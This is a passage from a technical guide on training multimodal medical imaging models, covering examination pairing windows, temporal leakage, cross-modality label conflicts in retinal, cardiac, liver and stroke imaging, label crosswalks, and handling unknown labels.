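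Accuracy was highest for examinations done within a day of each other at Columbia and within a month at Weill Cornell, and it did not fall steadily as the gap grew at either hospital. Raikhelkar and colleagues rightly call the analysis exploratory. They calculated significance from five training runs of the same model, which measures variation between runs but not between patients. The one-day group at Columbia has about 1,070 pairs. If 16% of them were abnormal, the margin of error on the group's AUROC would be about 0.04, well above the 0.014 difference between that group and the full set.

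Because the rows overlap, they also don't show the AUROC for the longest gaps separately. At Weill Cornell, the AUROC was 0.788 for the 54% of pairs with shorter gaps and 0.762 for the full set. AUROCs do not average exactly, but a rough calculation puts the remaining 46% near 0.73. The same calculation for Columbia gives about 0.77. The lower AUROC at longer gaps may partly reflect real changes in the heart, since the researchers acknowledge that treatment between the two tests could have altered the ejection fraction. It may also reflect differences between patients who have both tests within a week and patients who have them months apart.

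Even when the two scans were taken within a day of each other, the AUROC only reached about 0.80. Most of the model's errors therefore come from something other than the gap between the test scans, such as the limits of what a CT shows about a moving heart. The experiment doesn't show whether training on closer pairs would have produced a better model, because the researchers tested the same trained models at every gap.

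### Other measurements of accuracy against the gap

An even wider window made almost no difference to the AUROC of EchoNext-Mini, a public model that screens ECGs for structural heart disease. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested it on 45,878 MIMIC patients whose echocardiogram came up to a year after the ECG. The AUROC was 0.789, 0.791, 0.792 and 0.790 for windows of 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. Isleyen and Bulut (2026), in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, point out that the four groups are mostly the same people, because about three-quarters of patients had their echocardiogram within 15 days, so the overall AUROC could hide poor results at ten months. They ask for separate results for each time band, with the number of patients and the uncertainty.

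The same caution applies to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram model for predicting heart failure with preserved ejection fraction*. The model's AUROC was 0.81 overall and 0.80 after excluding pairs of examinations more than three months apart.

Studies that report results in separate time bands do find that AUROC falls as the gap grows. Vaid and colleagues ran their aortic stenosis model on ECGs recorded before the first echocardiogram that showed severe disease, with about 2,000 patients in each band. The AUROC was 0.72 at 3 to 6 months and at 6 to 12 months before the diagnosis, 0.67 at 12 to 18 months and 0.66 at 18 to 24 months. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for pulmonary hypertension*, a review, cites a similar pattern for DuBrock and colleagues' model, which detects high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Its AUROC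 was 0.86 and 0.81 at two hospitals when the ECG came 6 to 18 months before diagnosis. It fell with longer gaps but stayed at or above 0.79 and 0.73, respectively, for up to five years. In both studies, some patients may not yet have had the disease when the ECG was recorded. Their positive labels were then wrong for that date, even though the ECGs may have contained early signs.

Gaps also differ between sick and healthy patients. Lee and Jung (2026), in *Prediction of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, studied 4,529 emergency patients who had an echocardiogram within 30 days. The median wait was one day for those with a weak heart and two days for the rest. Lee and Jung argue that this limits the harm from long gaps, because they fall mainly on patients with normal hearts, whose results are less likely to change. This is plausible for their cohort, but the difference in gaps also means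 that narrowing the window changes the share of patients with the disease, so accuracy may differ between windows for reasons other than the passage of time.

### Stroke, where hours matter

A patient with a suspected stroke usually has a CT first. Diffusion-weighted MRI, which shows damaged brain tissue more clearly, often follows. In the Bergen Stroke Study, described in *Clinical presentation and diffusion weighted MRI of acute cerebral infarction*, the median time from the first symptoms was just under five hours to CT and just over two days to MRI. Only 419 of the 608 patients had the diffusion scan, and they were nine years younger on average than the others and had milder strokes.

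The brain changes a great deal in that time. *Improved Visualization and Quantification of Net Water Uptake* reports that small strokes deep in the brain take up more water over the first 36 hours, which makes them easier to see on CT. In its example images, uptake was 6% within six hours of the first symptoms, when no version of the CT showed the stroke, and 24% after more than a day.

Researchers often use a later MRI to label an early CT. *AsymFeX* (2026) uses a public set of 397 CT scans from the first 24 hours. Specialists outlined the damage on these scans with the help of an MRI taken up to 24 hours after the CT. In *Deep learning reconstruction for improving the visualization of acute brain infarct*, the MRI could be taken up to ten days later. An outline based on a later scan may include tissue that was still alive at the time of the CT, so a model that correctly leaves this tissue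 unmarked is scored as wrong.

When the disease changes this fast, a separate label for each date is safer than one label for the pair. *Bi-temporal Image-driven Acute Stroke Evolution Analysis* (2026) does this for 109 patients from Stavanger, Norway. One set of labels marks the damaged and threatened tissue on the admission CT, and another marks the final damage on an MRI that typically came 24 to 72 hours after the stroke began. The study also uses a public dataset, ISLES'24, in which the MRI came two to nine days later. Pooling the two datasets as "CT with follow-up MRI" would mix different stages of the same disease.

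Timing can also make a model look better than it is. In *Evaluation of Siemens Healthineers' StrokeSegApp for automated diffusion and perfusion lesion segmentation*, the software's outlines matched an expert's better when the MRI came later. A hospital that scans its patients later could therefore report better results with the same software.

### Keeping the future out of the inputs

The order of the two examinations matters as well as the time between them, because every input must exist when the tool is used. Suppose Anna's clinic wants a model that decides, on the day of the photograph, whether a patient needs a referral. If the training data include OCT scans from two weeks later, the model learns from scans that doctors ordered because they had already decided to refer. It may score well on old records, but the clinic won't have that scan when the model has to decide.

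The cardiomegaly dataset allows X-rays from up to 90 days after discharge. This may be harmless when the task is to recognise an enlarged heart on the X-ray. But if the same links were reused to predict death during the intensive care stay, every patient with an X-ray from after discharge would have survived the stay. A model could learn to recognise images taken outside intensive care and appear to predict survival.

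CT–LVEF could have a subtler data leak. The researchers checked which parts of the scans influenced the model most and found pacemakers and their wires among them. When the echocardiogram came first, doctors may have implanted the device because it revealed a weak heart, in which case the later CT shows the treatment. Seeing the device would help the model on old records but not with its intended patients, whose weak hearts nobody has noticed yet. Raikhelkar and colleagues analysed the two scan orders separately in their supplement, but their main figures combine them.

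Some teams specify which examination must come first. *Machine‐Reported Electrocardiographic Right Axis Deviation or Right Ventricular Hypertrophy* accepts an ECG from the seven days before the echocardiogram and excludes any ECG taken after it. Requiring both examinations on the same day does not fix their order, because a patient can have an ECG in the morning, treatment at noon and an X-ray in the evening. Shibata and colleagues' model can take its two inputs in either order, but their records lack the time of the X-ray, so they could not tell which examination came first or how many hours apart they were.

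The examination that supplies the label may come after the decision, and it often has to. The length of the gap then determines what the model does. If the echocardiogram follows two days later, the model detects disease that is already present, but if it follows eleven months later, the model may be predicting disease that has yet to develop. Isleyen and Bulut ask for studies to distinguish between these two uses.

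### Setting and reporting the window

The team should set the window from the pace of the disease. Repeat scans of untreated patients are one source. Suppose 200 such patients at Anna's clinic had two OCT scans about 90 days apart, and 20 of them changed. The estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 15%. Solving the formula for the gap gives the longest window for a chosen error $p$:

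$$\Delta = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{\lambda}$$

If the team accepts a 5% chance of change at the edge of the window, the window can be 44 days long (28 to 64 days across the confidence interval). A 30-day window would be sensible. Doctors tend to repeat scans when they suspect a change, so the true rate of change may be lower. The team should also check some pairs taken a week or two apart, in case a few unstable patients change early.

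The eligibility rule also needs to state which examination comes first, and to give the allowed gap in hours if the disease changes quickly. When a patient has several pairs, choosing the one with the shortest gap can leave ties. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* broke ties by taking the earliest ECG, then the earliest delivery date, then the earliest echocardiogram.

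Next, the team removes pairs in which the patient was treated between the two scans. Finding these pairs requires drug and procedure records as well as the image archives. At Anna's clinic, this step removed 60 pairs. Patients who start treatment tend to have worse disease, so removing them leaves a cohort with milder disease. If a patient also has an OCT scan from before the treatment, the team can use that scan instead and keep the patient.

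The report should give the median gap, the quartiles and the number of pairs in each time band, separately for each hospital and for patients with and without the disease. A new hospital needs these figures to check that its own gaps are similar, but many studies leave them out. According to *Assessing the diagnostic accuracy of CT perfusion*, a review of a CT method that maps blood flow in the brain, most studies of the core of the stroke did not record the typical time to the reference scan. The reported times ranged from about half an hour to several days.

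Finally, the team should test the finished model in narrower time bands that don't overlap, such as 0 to 7, 8 to 30 and 31 to 90 days, and give a confidence interval for each. If there are enough pairs, it should also retrain the model on the close pairs alone and test both versions on the same close pairs. If the retrained version does better, training on the pairs further apart in time made the original model worse. If accuracy falls only in the longest band, the team should compare the age, illness and reason for scanning of those patients with the rest before attributing the drop to the time gap.

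## Reconciling labels made on different scans

Two scans taken minutes apart can still get conflicting labels, so a short pairing window is not enough to determine the correct label for a pair. The scans may show different signs of the disease, or the annotation schemes may use different rules. Two readers may judge the same image differently. One label may describe a whole patient while the other describes an eye, a lesion or a pixel. Better training for readers helps with only some of these causes, so a team should find the cause before choosing a remedy.

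### Where the disagreement comes from

*Ultrasound as the Primary Predictor of Perioperative Hemorrhage* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ultrasound with MRI for judging whether the placenta had attached too deeply to the womb in 47 pregnant women whose placenta lay over or near the cervix. One doctor read the ultrasound scans and another read the MRI scans, without seeing each other's results. Both graded deep attachment as "none", "suspected" or "likely", and their grades matched for only 21 women. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.26.

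Putting both scans on one scale did not make the same signs visible on both, and agreement depended heavily on the sign. For structural signs, such as thinning of the muscle behind the placenta, kappa was 0.54. For abnormal blood vessels it was 0.085, and the ultrasound reader found them in 32 women while the MRI reader found them in 19. Ultrasound can detect moving blood, and the researchers suggest that MRI without an injected contrast agent may under-represent it.

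Labelling rules can change a label even when the image and the reader stay the same. Krogh and colleagues followed a Norwegian guideline that counts any hard exudate in the central part of the retina as macular edema, and so labelled 34 patients as having edema on photographs. In 13 of them, the exudates lay more than one disc diameter (the width of the optic nerve head, about 1.5 mm) from the centre of the macula. Under a guideline that ignored those distant exudates, only 21 patients would have been labelled as having edema.

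Readers also agree more on some scans than on others. In *Standardization of Imaging Criteria for Detecting Macular Fibrosis*, seven experts looked for scar tissue in eyes with age-related macular degeneration. Kappa was 0.54 on photographs, 0.32 on angiograms and 0.29 on OCT. Yet OCT had a slightly higher AUROC than photographs against the study's reference standard (0.72 versus 0.69), so the scan on which readers agree most is not necessarily the most accurate. Consistent differences in how strict the graders were accounted for less than 4% of the variation on OCT, so adjusting for them would have achieved little.

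The unit being labeled also matters. *Association between macular edema area on optical coherence tomography and Amsler grid* (Wolf and Michelson, 2026) found diabetic macular edema in 90 of 1,444 eyes (6.2%) from 722 patients. If every affected patient had edema in both eyes, 6.2% of patients had the disease, but if each had it in only one eye, 12.5% did. The mismatch is larger between more distant kinds of data. As Tang and colleagues point out, pathology images show cells while radiology shows whole organs, so a label for a microscope slide may apply to a tiny part of a CT scan.

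### Photographs and OCT in 300 Norwegian patients

Krogh and colleagues photographed both eyes of 300 patients with diabetes and scanned them with OCT. They found edema in 34 patients by photograph and in 37 by OCT, and report that the photographs had a sensitivity of 70.3% and a specificity of 97% against OCT. Those rates imply this table:

| | OCT: edema | OCT: no edema | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
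| Photograph: edema | 26 | 8 | 34 |
| Photograph: no edema | 11 | 255 | 266 |
| Total | 37 | 263 | 300 |

The labels from the two scans conflict for 19 of the 300 patients, even though the totals of 34 and 37 are close. The labels match for the other 281 patients, or 93.7%. Chance alone would give 79.1% agreement, so kappa is about 0.70.

Most of this conflict must come from what each scan shows and the rule applied to it, because the grading of the photographs was consistent. A nurse or optometrist and an ophthalmologist graded them separately and disagreed about the presence of edema in only six patients (kappa 0.91). Some of the eight patients with edema on the photograph but not on OCT may have had exudates far from the centre, with no thickening for OCT to detect.

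A model that reproduced the OCT labels perfectly would find only 26 of the 34 cases in the photograph labels, a sensitivity of 76%, with a specificity of 96%. None of its 19 apparent errors would be a misreading of the OCT scan. A model that only detected exudates could score 100% on the same test while missing 11 of the 37 patients with a thickened macula.

Labels from the two scans may agree less often for individual eyes than these figures suggest. Krogh and colleagues used the worse eye for each patient, so someone with exudates only in the right eye and thickening only in the left would count as positive on both scans. A team that trains on single eyes should rebuild the table with one entry per eye.

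### One name for several conditions

"Macular edema" also means different things in different datasets. *A reinforcement learning approach for VQA validation* (2023) grades it from photographs by exudates alone: grade 0 for none, grade 1 if they lie more than one disc diameter from the centre, and grade 2 if they lie within that distance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Application of artificial intelligence-based dual-modality analysis*, looked for a star-shaped pattern of cysts on photographs of 600 patients in Shanghai. On OCT, they counted swelling, cysts or fluid under the retina from any cause as edema. Of the 43 patients whose edema both the doctors and the software found on OCT, only 20 had diabetic macular edema.

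Definitions based on thickness also differ. Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, required at least 250 microns at the centre point, measured by hand. *Systemic–retinal inflammatory crosstalk in diabetic macular edema* required at least 300 microns, calculated by the scanner's software. In the Korean national health survey, according to Choi, Choi and Yoo (2025) in *Automated and code-free development of a risk calculator using ChatGPT-4*, an eye qualified if it had 300 microns of thickening near the centre, exudates near the centre with thickening beside them, or a thickened area at least as large as the optic disc that came within one disc diameter of the centre.

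Suppose Anna Berg's right macula is 280 microns thick at the centre by either method. It has no exudates or cysts, and the thickened area is smaller than the optic disc.

| Rule | Label for Anna's right eye |
|---|---|
| Krogh and colleagues, photograph | No edema |
| Krogh and colleagues, OCT | Edema, if the ophthalmologist judges the macula thickened |
| Varadarajan and colleagues, OCT | Edema |
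| *Systemic–retinal inflammatory crosstalk in diabetic macular edema*, OCT | No edema |
| Choi and colleagues, combined criteria | No edema |

The Korean survey found edema in 37 of 2,460 people with diabetes (1.5%), while the Norwegian clinic found it on OCT in 12.3%. Much of that gap is probably because one was a population survey and the other a hospital clinic, but they also defined edema differently, and we can't tell from the two percentages alone how much each difference contributes.

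### CT, MRI and ultrasound of the liver

Using the same annotation scheme for both scans removes one source of conflict between labels, but studies of liver lesions show that some conflict remains. The Liver Imaging Reporting and Data System (LI-RADS) sorts lesions in high-risk patients by how likely they are to be hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. LR-3 lesions have an intermediate chance of being cancer, LR-4 lesions are probably hepatocellular carcinoma and LR-5 lesions definitely are. The same rules apply to CT and MRI, and are based on the lesion's size and on features such as whether it brightens and then fades after an injection of contrast agent.

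Müller, Jorg and colleagues (2025), in *LI-RADS*, studied 68 lesions in 26 patients who had CT and MRI within 30 days. Three radiologists read every scan over two sessions two weeks apart. In the first session they saw CT for half of the patients and MRI for the other half, and in the second they saw the reverse. Agreement between the readers was 0.85 on CT and 0.87 on MRI, where 1 is complete agreement. Agreement between each reader's own CT and MRI categories was only 0.67 to 0.72.

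The lesion, the reader and the scheme were the same in that second comparison, so much of the drop probably comes from the scans. Some may come from changes in the lesions, since the scans were 19 days apart on average, or from readers who would have judged the same scan differently on a second look. Differences between features also suggest that the scans caused much of the drop. Each reader's size measurements agreed almost perfectly between CT and MRI, at 0.95 or above, but agreement on whether the lesion had a visible capsule ranged from 0.24 to 0.61.

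Ten of the patients had a conventional CT, and 16 had a photon-counting CT, a newer design with finer detail and less image noise.

| | Conventional CT | Photon-counting CT |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 27 | 41 |
| Agreement between readers on CT | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Agreement between CT and MRI, by reader | 0.52 to 0.64 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Lesions in a higher category on MRI | 26% to 41% | 7% to 10% |
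| Lesions in a lower category on MRI | 0% to 15% | 10% to 12% |

The paper's abstract gives 0.88 for readers on conventional CT, but its results section and confidence interval support 0.78. The newer scanner seems to bring CT labels closer to MRI labels, though the two groups contain different patients and the uncertainty is large. One reader's agreement with MRI was 0.60 on conventional CT (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.82) and 0.72 on the newer CT (0.53 to 0.84). If the difference is real, a dataset pooled from several hospitals would contain more label conflicts from those with older scanners, and most of these conflicts would be in the same direction.

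Ultrasound has its own version of LI-RADS. *CEUS and CT/MRI LI-RADS in Association With Serum Biomarkers* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2022) applied this version and the CT/MRI version to 55 tumours that tissue tests had confirmed as hepatocellular carcinoma. One reader graded the ultrasound scans and another graded the CT or MRI scans. The categories matched for 32 tumours (58%), but kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.003.

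Both results are correct. CT or MRI put 45 of the tumours in LR-5 and ultrasound put 38 there. (The paper prints the first total as 44, but its row adds up to 45.) Shuffling the ultrasound categories at random among the patients would still leave most tumours in LR-5 on both scans and would produce about 31.9 matches on average. The actual 32 is almost exactly that. In the notation used earlier, $P_o$ is 0.582 and $P_e$ is 0.580:

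$$\kappa = \frac{0.5818 - 0.5805}{1 - 0.5805} \approx 0.003$$

Every tumour in this group had the same diagnosis, so kappa could only measure whether the two scans picked out the same tumours as unusual. They did not, as ultrasound put 11 in LR-M, the category for cancers that do not look specifically like this one, while CT and MRI put none there. This kappa is a poor guide to how well the scans would agree in a clinic that sees both cancers and harmless lesions. *Current State of Evidence for Use of MRI in LI‐RADS* cites a pooled kappa of 0.76 between readers of contrast ultrasound, so the disagreement between scans does not mean that ultrasound readers are guessing. When most cases fall in one category, a team should publish the full table alongside kappa.

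### What conflicting labels do to a joint model

Suppose two hospitals contribute eyes like Anna's, swollen but without exudates. One labels them from OCT as "edema" and supplies 60% of them, and the other labels them from photographs as "no edema". If the model cannot tell the hospitals apart, it has to give all these eyes about the same probability $p$. With a share $q$ labelled "edema", its average training loss is:

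$$L(p) = -\left[q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

This is lowest at $p = q$, so the model learns to output 0.6. That number reflects only how many cases each hospital sent, even though it could be mistaken for uncertainty about whether these eyes, all of which are swollen, have the disease.

Liu, Wei and Wu (2026), in *SNR-Adaptive Unified Diffusion for Multi-Task Medical Image Segmentation*, combined three datasets of heart scans to train one model that outlines parts of the heart. One dataset labels the left ventricle, while another labels only the left atrium and leaves the ventricle as background. With shared outputs, the model's Dice score for the atrium (a measure of overlap between two outlines) fell from 90.3% to 83.4%. They attribute the drop to both the conflicting labels and the larger corrections from the dataset with more structures, but the result does not show how much each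 contributed. The score rose to 91.2% after they gave each dataset its own outputs and made several other changes.

A model that can recognise the hospital can fit both sets of labels more easily, by outputting nearly 1 for Anna's kind of eye at the hospital that labels from OCT and nearly 0 at the other. It then scores well on held-out patients from both, as the lung cancer networks described earlier did. At a third hospital, its output depends on which of the first two hospitals' images the new ones resemble. Liu and colleagues saw a related problem when they gave their heart model a signal identifying the dataset each scan came from. This helped it transfer between MRI and CT, but they report that it reduced accuracy on a make of scanner absent from training, so they removed the signal for that task.

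Labels also limit what a model can learn and how well it can appear to perform. *MS-DKC* (2026) uses the term "supervision mismatch" for training and scoring that assume more certainty than the labels support. *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation* (2020) reports that networks of the same design, reading only retinal photographs, reached an AUROC of 0.85 for macular edema when trained on labels from OCT, but 0.74 when trained on labels from exudates. The photographs contain information about swelling that labels based on exudates do not capture.

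Varadarajan and colleagues trained a model on photographs labelled from OCT, then compared it with three retinal specialists who read the same photographs. Measured against OCT, the model had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%. The specialists had similar sensitivity, but their specificity was only 45% to 50%. If the specialists' labels had been the reference instead, many of the model's correct answers would have counted as mistakes.

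This makes published averages hard to interpret. *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.964 for detecting edema from photographs, well above the 0.89 that Varadarajan and colleagues obtained against OCT. If some of the pooled studies based their labels on exudates, their accuracy partly measures how well the models detect exudates.

The choice of reference standard can determine in advance whether a second scan will seem useful. The next table is based on the Norwegian counts and the assumption that each scan is read exactly as the clinic's graders read it.

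| Definition of edema | Patients with edema | Photograph alone: sensitivity, specificity | OCT alone: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on photograph | 34 | 100%, 100% | 76%, 96% |
| Positive on OCT | 37 | 70%, 97% | 100%, 100% |
| Positive on either | 45 | 76%, 100% | 82%, 100% |
| Positive on both | 26 | 100%, 97% | 100%, 96% |

A model with both inputs could reach 100% in every row, because each label is only a combination of the two readings. If OCT supplies the label, the photograph cannot improve on a perfect reading of the OCT. If a positive reading on either scan makes the patient positive, neither scan alone can find every case, so the joint model scores higher by definition. This scoring is circular because the reference standard comes from the model's own inputs, so it cannot show whether using both scans finds more patients who need treatment.

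The Shanghai study by Liu and colleagues scored its OCT software against ophthalmologists who had read the same OCT images. It reports a sensitivity of 91%, although its counts (43 of 49 patients) give 88%. Both figures measure how well the software reproduces the doctors' reading. If the doctors and the software both label a shadow as fluid, the software is scored as correct.

### Choosing the target and the reference standard

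The first step is to write down one clinical target for the whole project, before anyone maps labels. The target should specify the condition, the unit, the date and the decision that depends on it. For Anna's clinic it could be "swelling that involves the centre of the macula, in this eye, on the day of the scans, for referral within a month". The centre matters because most major trials of injections for macular edema used OCT thickness to decide who was eligible, as Varadarajan and colleagues explain. Exudates far from the centre may still deserve follow-up, but they belong to a different target.

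The reference standard should be independent of both scans where possible. Lee and colleagues used what the surgeon found at delivery, which confirmed the abnormal placenta in 18 of the 47 women. Against that standard, the grade "likely" had a sensitivity of 56% on ultrasound and 50% on MRI, so each reader missed about half of the cases. Measuring agreement between the scans could not have revealed this. The surgical standard is also imperfect, because tissue tests confirmed the diagnosis in only five women and the surgeons may well have known the scan results when they judged the placenta.

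For liver lesions, a tissue sample is the obvious independent standard. But requiring one limits the test to patients who had surgery or a biopsy, and doctors rarely take tissue from a lesion that looks harmless. A team can add patients whose lesions stayed stable over a long follow-up, provided it sets the length of follow-up in advance.

Macular edema is harder because doctors now use OCT to help define the condition they treat. A clinic can take a second OCT scan at the same visit, keep it out of the model's inputs and have separate readers grade it. Reproducing a random flaw in the first scan then doesn't improve the model's score. The reference still favours OCT over the photograph, so a fair report would describe the photograph's results as agreement with OCT. Vision after treatment could be a more independent test, but it takes months to obtain and also depends on the treatment.

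### Blind reading and adjudication

Each scan needs its own label from someone who has not seen the other scan. A grader who knows that Anna's OCT shows swelling may notice a faint change in her photograph and call it edema. The photograph label would then contain information from the OCT, so the agreement between the scans would look higher than it is. The Shanghai ophthalmologists never had both images at once. Müller and colleagues separated the two readings by two weeks, but with only 26 patients, a radiologist might still remember an unusual liver.

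At least two people should read each scan, with a rule for settling disagreements. In the Norwegian study, a retina specialist who could not see the earlier grades made the final decision. In the Korean survey, a committee reviewed the images and reached consensus. An independent third reader avoids the pressure to agree with a senior colleague, while a committee can discuss a difficult image and refine the rule. Either way, the team should keep the separate grades, because labels the first two readers agreed on are more reliable than those they disagreed on.

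The third reader settles disagreements about what one image shows, but the labels from Anna's two scans can conflict without either being wrong. A vote between the two graders would then discard a correct observation. The team should store both findings and add a separate label for the patient's condition, based on the reference standard. The people who set that label may need to see all the clinical evidence, but they should not see the model's output.

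If the reference standard is too expensive to use on every patient, the clinic should use it on those whose scans conflict and on a random sample of those whose scans agree. In the Norwegian group, the scans conflict for 19 patients and agree for 281. Examining only the 19 would not correct the labels of patients whom both scans got wrong, so the accuracy calculated from the corrected labels would be too high. If the clinic checks 60 of the 281 and finds no errors, the true error rate among the 281 could still be about 5%, or 14 patients.

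### Writing the crosswalk

The label crosswalk should also record which original categories have no equivalent in the target. A large European collection of cancer images, INCISIVE, shows why this matters. Tsave, Kosvyra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Dimensional Framework for Data Quality Assurance in Cancer Imaging Repositories*, list six labels for breast lesions on mammograms and three on MRI. A cautious crosswalk between them could look like this:

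| Mammogram label | MRI label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Benign | Same meaning, to check on lesions with both scans |
| Suspicious or indeterminate | Suspicious or indeterminate | Same name, but each scan may leave different lesions undecided |
| Malignant | Malignant | Same meaning, to check on lesions with both scans |
| Calcification | Unknown | Calcium can occur in benign and malignant lesions |
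| Surgical clip | Excluded | A clip is not a lesion |
| Lymph node | Unknown | The label does not say whether the node contains cancer |

Merging detailed categories into a broad one is usually safe, but splitting a broad category requires information that the label does not contain. For example, a reader would have to go back to the images to divide findings labeled only "calcification" into benign and malignant.

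Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, had to match two sets of labels to test a model on outside data. Their own dataset, CT-RATE, contains 25,692 chest CT scans from a hospital in Istanbul, with labels for 18 abnormalities. The outside dataset, RAD-ChestCT, has no label for "mosaic attenuation", a patchy pattern in the lungs, so they left that finding out. RAD-ChestCT also has a single label for calcification, while CT-RATE has one for artery walls in general and another for the arteries of the heart. The researchers used the higher of the model's two scores as its calcification score.

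Taking the higher of the two scores is a reasonable way to rank patients, but it doesn't produce a proper probability. If the model gives 0.30 for one type of calcium and 0.45 for the other, the chance of at least one is between 0.45 and 0.75, depending on how often they occur together. The higher score is the lowest value in that range, so the predicted risks will tend to be too low even if both scores are well calibrated. The outside label may also cover calcium elsewhere in the chest, such as in a lymph node, which neither score was designed to detect.

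A paired cohort can be used to estimate how likely a finding on one scan is to appear on the other. In the Norwegian data, 26 of the 34 patients with edema on the photograph also had it on OCT, so a photograph labelled "edema" could be assigned a 76% chance of edema on OCT. A photograph labelled "no edema" could be assigned a 4% chance, because 11 of the 266 patients without edema on the photograph had it on OCT. Some training methods accept such fractions as labels. The 76% figure has a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 88%, and it may not apply elsewhere. Varadarajan and colleagues cite a study in which only 42% of patients with hard exudates had edema on OCT. Reported figures differ even for British screening, where false positives reach 42% according to *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging* and exceed 79% according to the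 Shanghai paper by Liu and colleagues. Each hospital should therefore estimate these probabilities from its own patients.

Some teams avoid the crosswalk by keeping every dataset's categories separate. *MMIS-Net for Retinal Fluid Segmentation and Detection* (2025) treats the same structure as a different class in each dataset, because the annotation rules are unknown and may differ. This prevents contradictory training targets, but the model produces several versions of "retinal fluid", and a new hospital has to decide which one matches its practice. A crosswalk takes more work at the start, but the model produces only one version.

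Whichever method a team chooses, it should keep the original labels next to the mapped ones and record the scheme and its version, the reader, and the scan the reader used. Original measurements are even more useful. Because Varadarajan and colleagues had stored thickness in microns, they could repeat their test at cut-offs of 280 and 300 microns without new readings or a new model. They could not have done this with only "yes" and "no" labels at 250 microns. The measurements are also needed for a fair comparison with any hospital that joins later and uses a different definition.

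The files need checking as well as the definitions. Tsave and colleagues compared each mask, the file that marks a lesion's outline, with the series of images it accompanied. The image area and number of slices matched for 99.5% of masks in prostate cancer and 95.8% in lung cancer, but for only 58.7% in colorectal cancer and 33.4% in breast cancer. The mismatches arose because clinicians had drawn the outline on one series, and the same outline also accompanied other series with a different area or number of slices. Most of these masks are probably usable, because the coordinates stored in the files allow them to be realigned. A team that didn't realign them would train its model on outlines that sit beside the lesion, and some training software would accept them without a warning. Displaying a few dozen masks over their images is a quick way to catch this.

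### Unknown is not absent

In the same collection, 32.8% of masks for breast cancer, 51.6% for colorectal cancer and 95% for prostate cancer were empty. Tsave and colleagues interpret an empty mask to mean the scan had nothing to outline, because it came from a healthy person or was taken after treatment. But a mask would also be empty if the annotator never got to the scan. The label should therefore have three values (present, absent and unknown), and an annotator should have to choose "absent" explicitly.

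Reports create the same ambiguity. For CT-RATE, Hamamci and colleagues labelled 1,000 radiology reports by hand, trained a language model on them and used it to label the rest. If a report did not mention a finding, they counted it as absent. Suppose 1,000 patients have a minor finding and radiologists leave it out of 200 reports because it is unrelated to the reason for the scan. Training then includes 200 false "absent" labels, and a model that correctly detects all 1,000 cases has 200 of them scored as false alarms. The team also used its report-reading model to label a second outside test set, from Pittsburgh. Any consistent mistake by the report-reading model appears in both the training and the test labels, so the test cannot detect it.

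During training, the software can skip unknown labels. For each finding $n$, let $y_n$ be 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $p_n$ be the model's probability. A further number, $m_n$, is 1 if the label is known and 0 if it is not:

$$L = -\sum_n m_n\left[y_n\ln p_n + (1-y_n)\ln(1-p_n)\right]$$

Suppose Anna's scans are labeled "edema present", but nobody checked for scar tissue. The model gives a probability of 0.7 for edema and 0.6 for scarring. The edema term is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. If the file records scarring as absent, the software adds −ln 0.4, or 0.92, and most of the correction teaches the model that Anna has no scar. If the file marks scarring as unknown, $m_n$ is 0, so the scarring term disappears and the model learns only from the edema label.

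Outlines need a slightly different method when each pixel can belong to only one structure. *Comparison of Loss Functions for Robust Deep Learning-based Echocardiography Segmentation* (Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2026) combined ultrasound datasets of the heart. Two have outlines of the left ventricle, its muscle and the left atrium, but the largest has outlines of only the ventricle, so its "background" includes muscle and atrium. Suppose the model gives one such background pixel a probability of 0.6 for atrium, 0.1 for muscle, 0.1 for ventricle and 0.2 for true background. The standard loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, which penalises the model for what may be a correct answer. The marginal loss first adds the probabilities of everything "background" could mean in this dataset, 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the loss falls to −ln 0.9, or 0.11. It still penalises any probability the model gives to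 ventricle, so the model still learns that the pixel is not ventricle.

Islam and colleagues compared the marginal loss with two methods that skip missing labels. All three worked well within a single dataset. Across datasets with different image characteristics, the marginal loss and a skipping method like the one in the formula above performed best when one structure lacked labels, and the marginal loss performed best when more than one structure lacked them. These methods address missing labels, but not differences in where two hospitals draw the edge of the same structure. The researchers had to remove some outlines by hand because the muscle of the left ventricle ran into that of the right.

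Skipping also fails if a dataset records a finding only when it is present. If every unmentioned case is marked unknown, the model sees only positive examples and could minimise its loss by answering "present" for everyone. The team needs some confirmed negatives, which it can get by asking a radiologist to reread a random sample of scans whose reports do not mention the finding. If 6 of 300 have it, an unmentioned finding is absent about 98% of the time, and labelling the remaining unmentioned cases as absent may be acceptable. If 60 of 300 have it, the team should train on the reread scans and leave the others unknown.

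## Training when many patients lack one of the scans

Anna Berg's clinic has photographs of 10,000 patients but only 1,000 usable pairs. Training only on the pairs leaves out nine-tenths of the patients. Other methods can include those patients, but each relies on an assumption about why the second scan is missing.

The extra patients also need labels. If the edema label comes from OCT, most of the other 9,000 photographs have none. A network can learn from unlabeled photographs what retinas look like in general, but not which ones have edema. The examples below therefore assume that a doctor at the clinic examined every patient through a magnifying lens and recorded whether the macula was swollen.

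### Why hiding scans at random is a poor imitation

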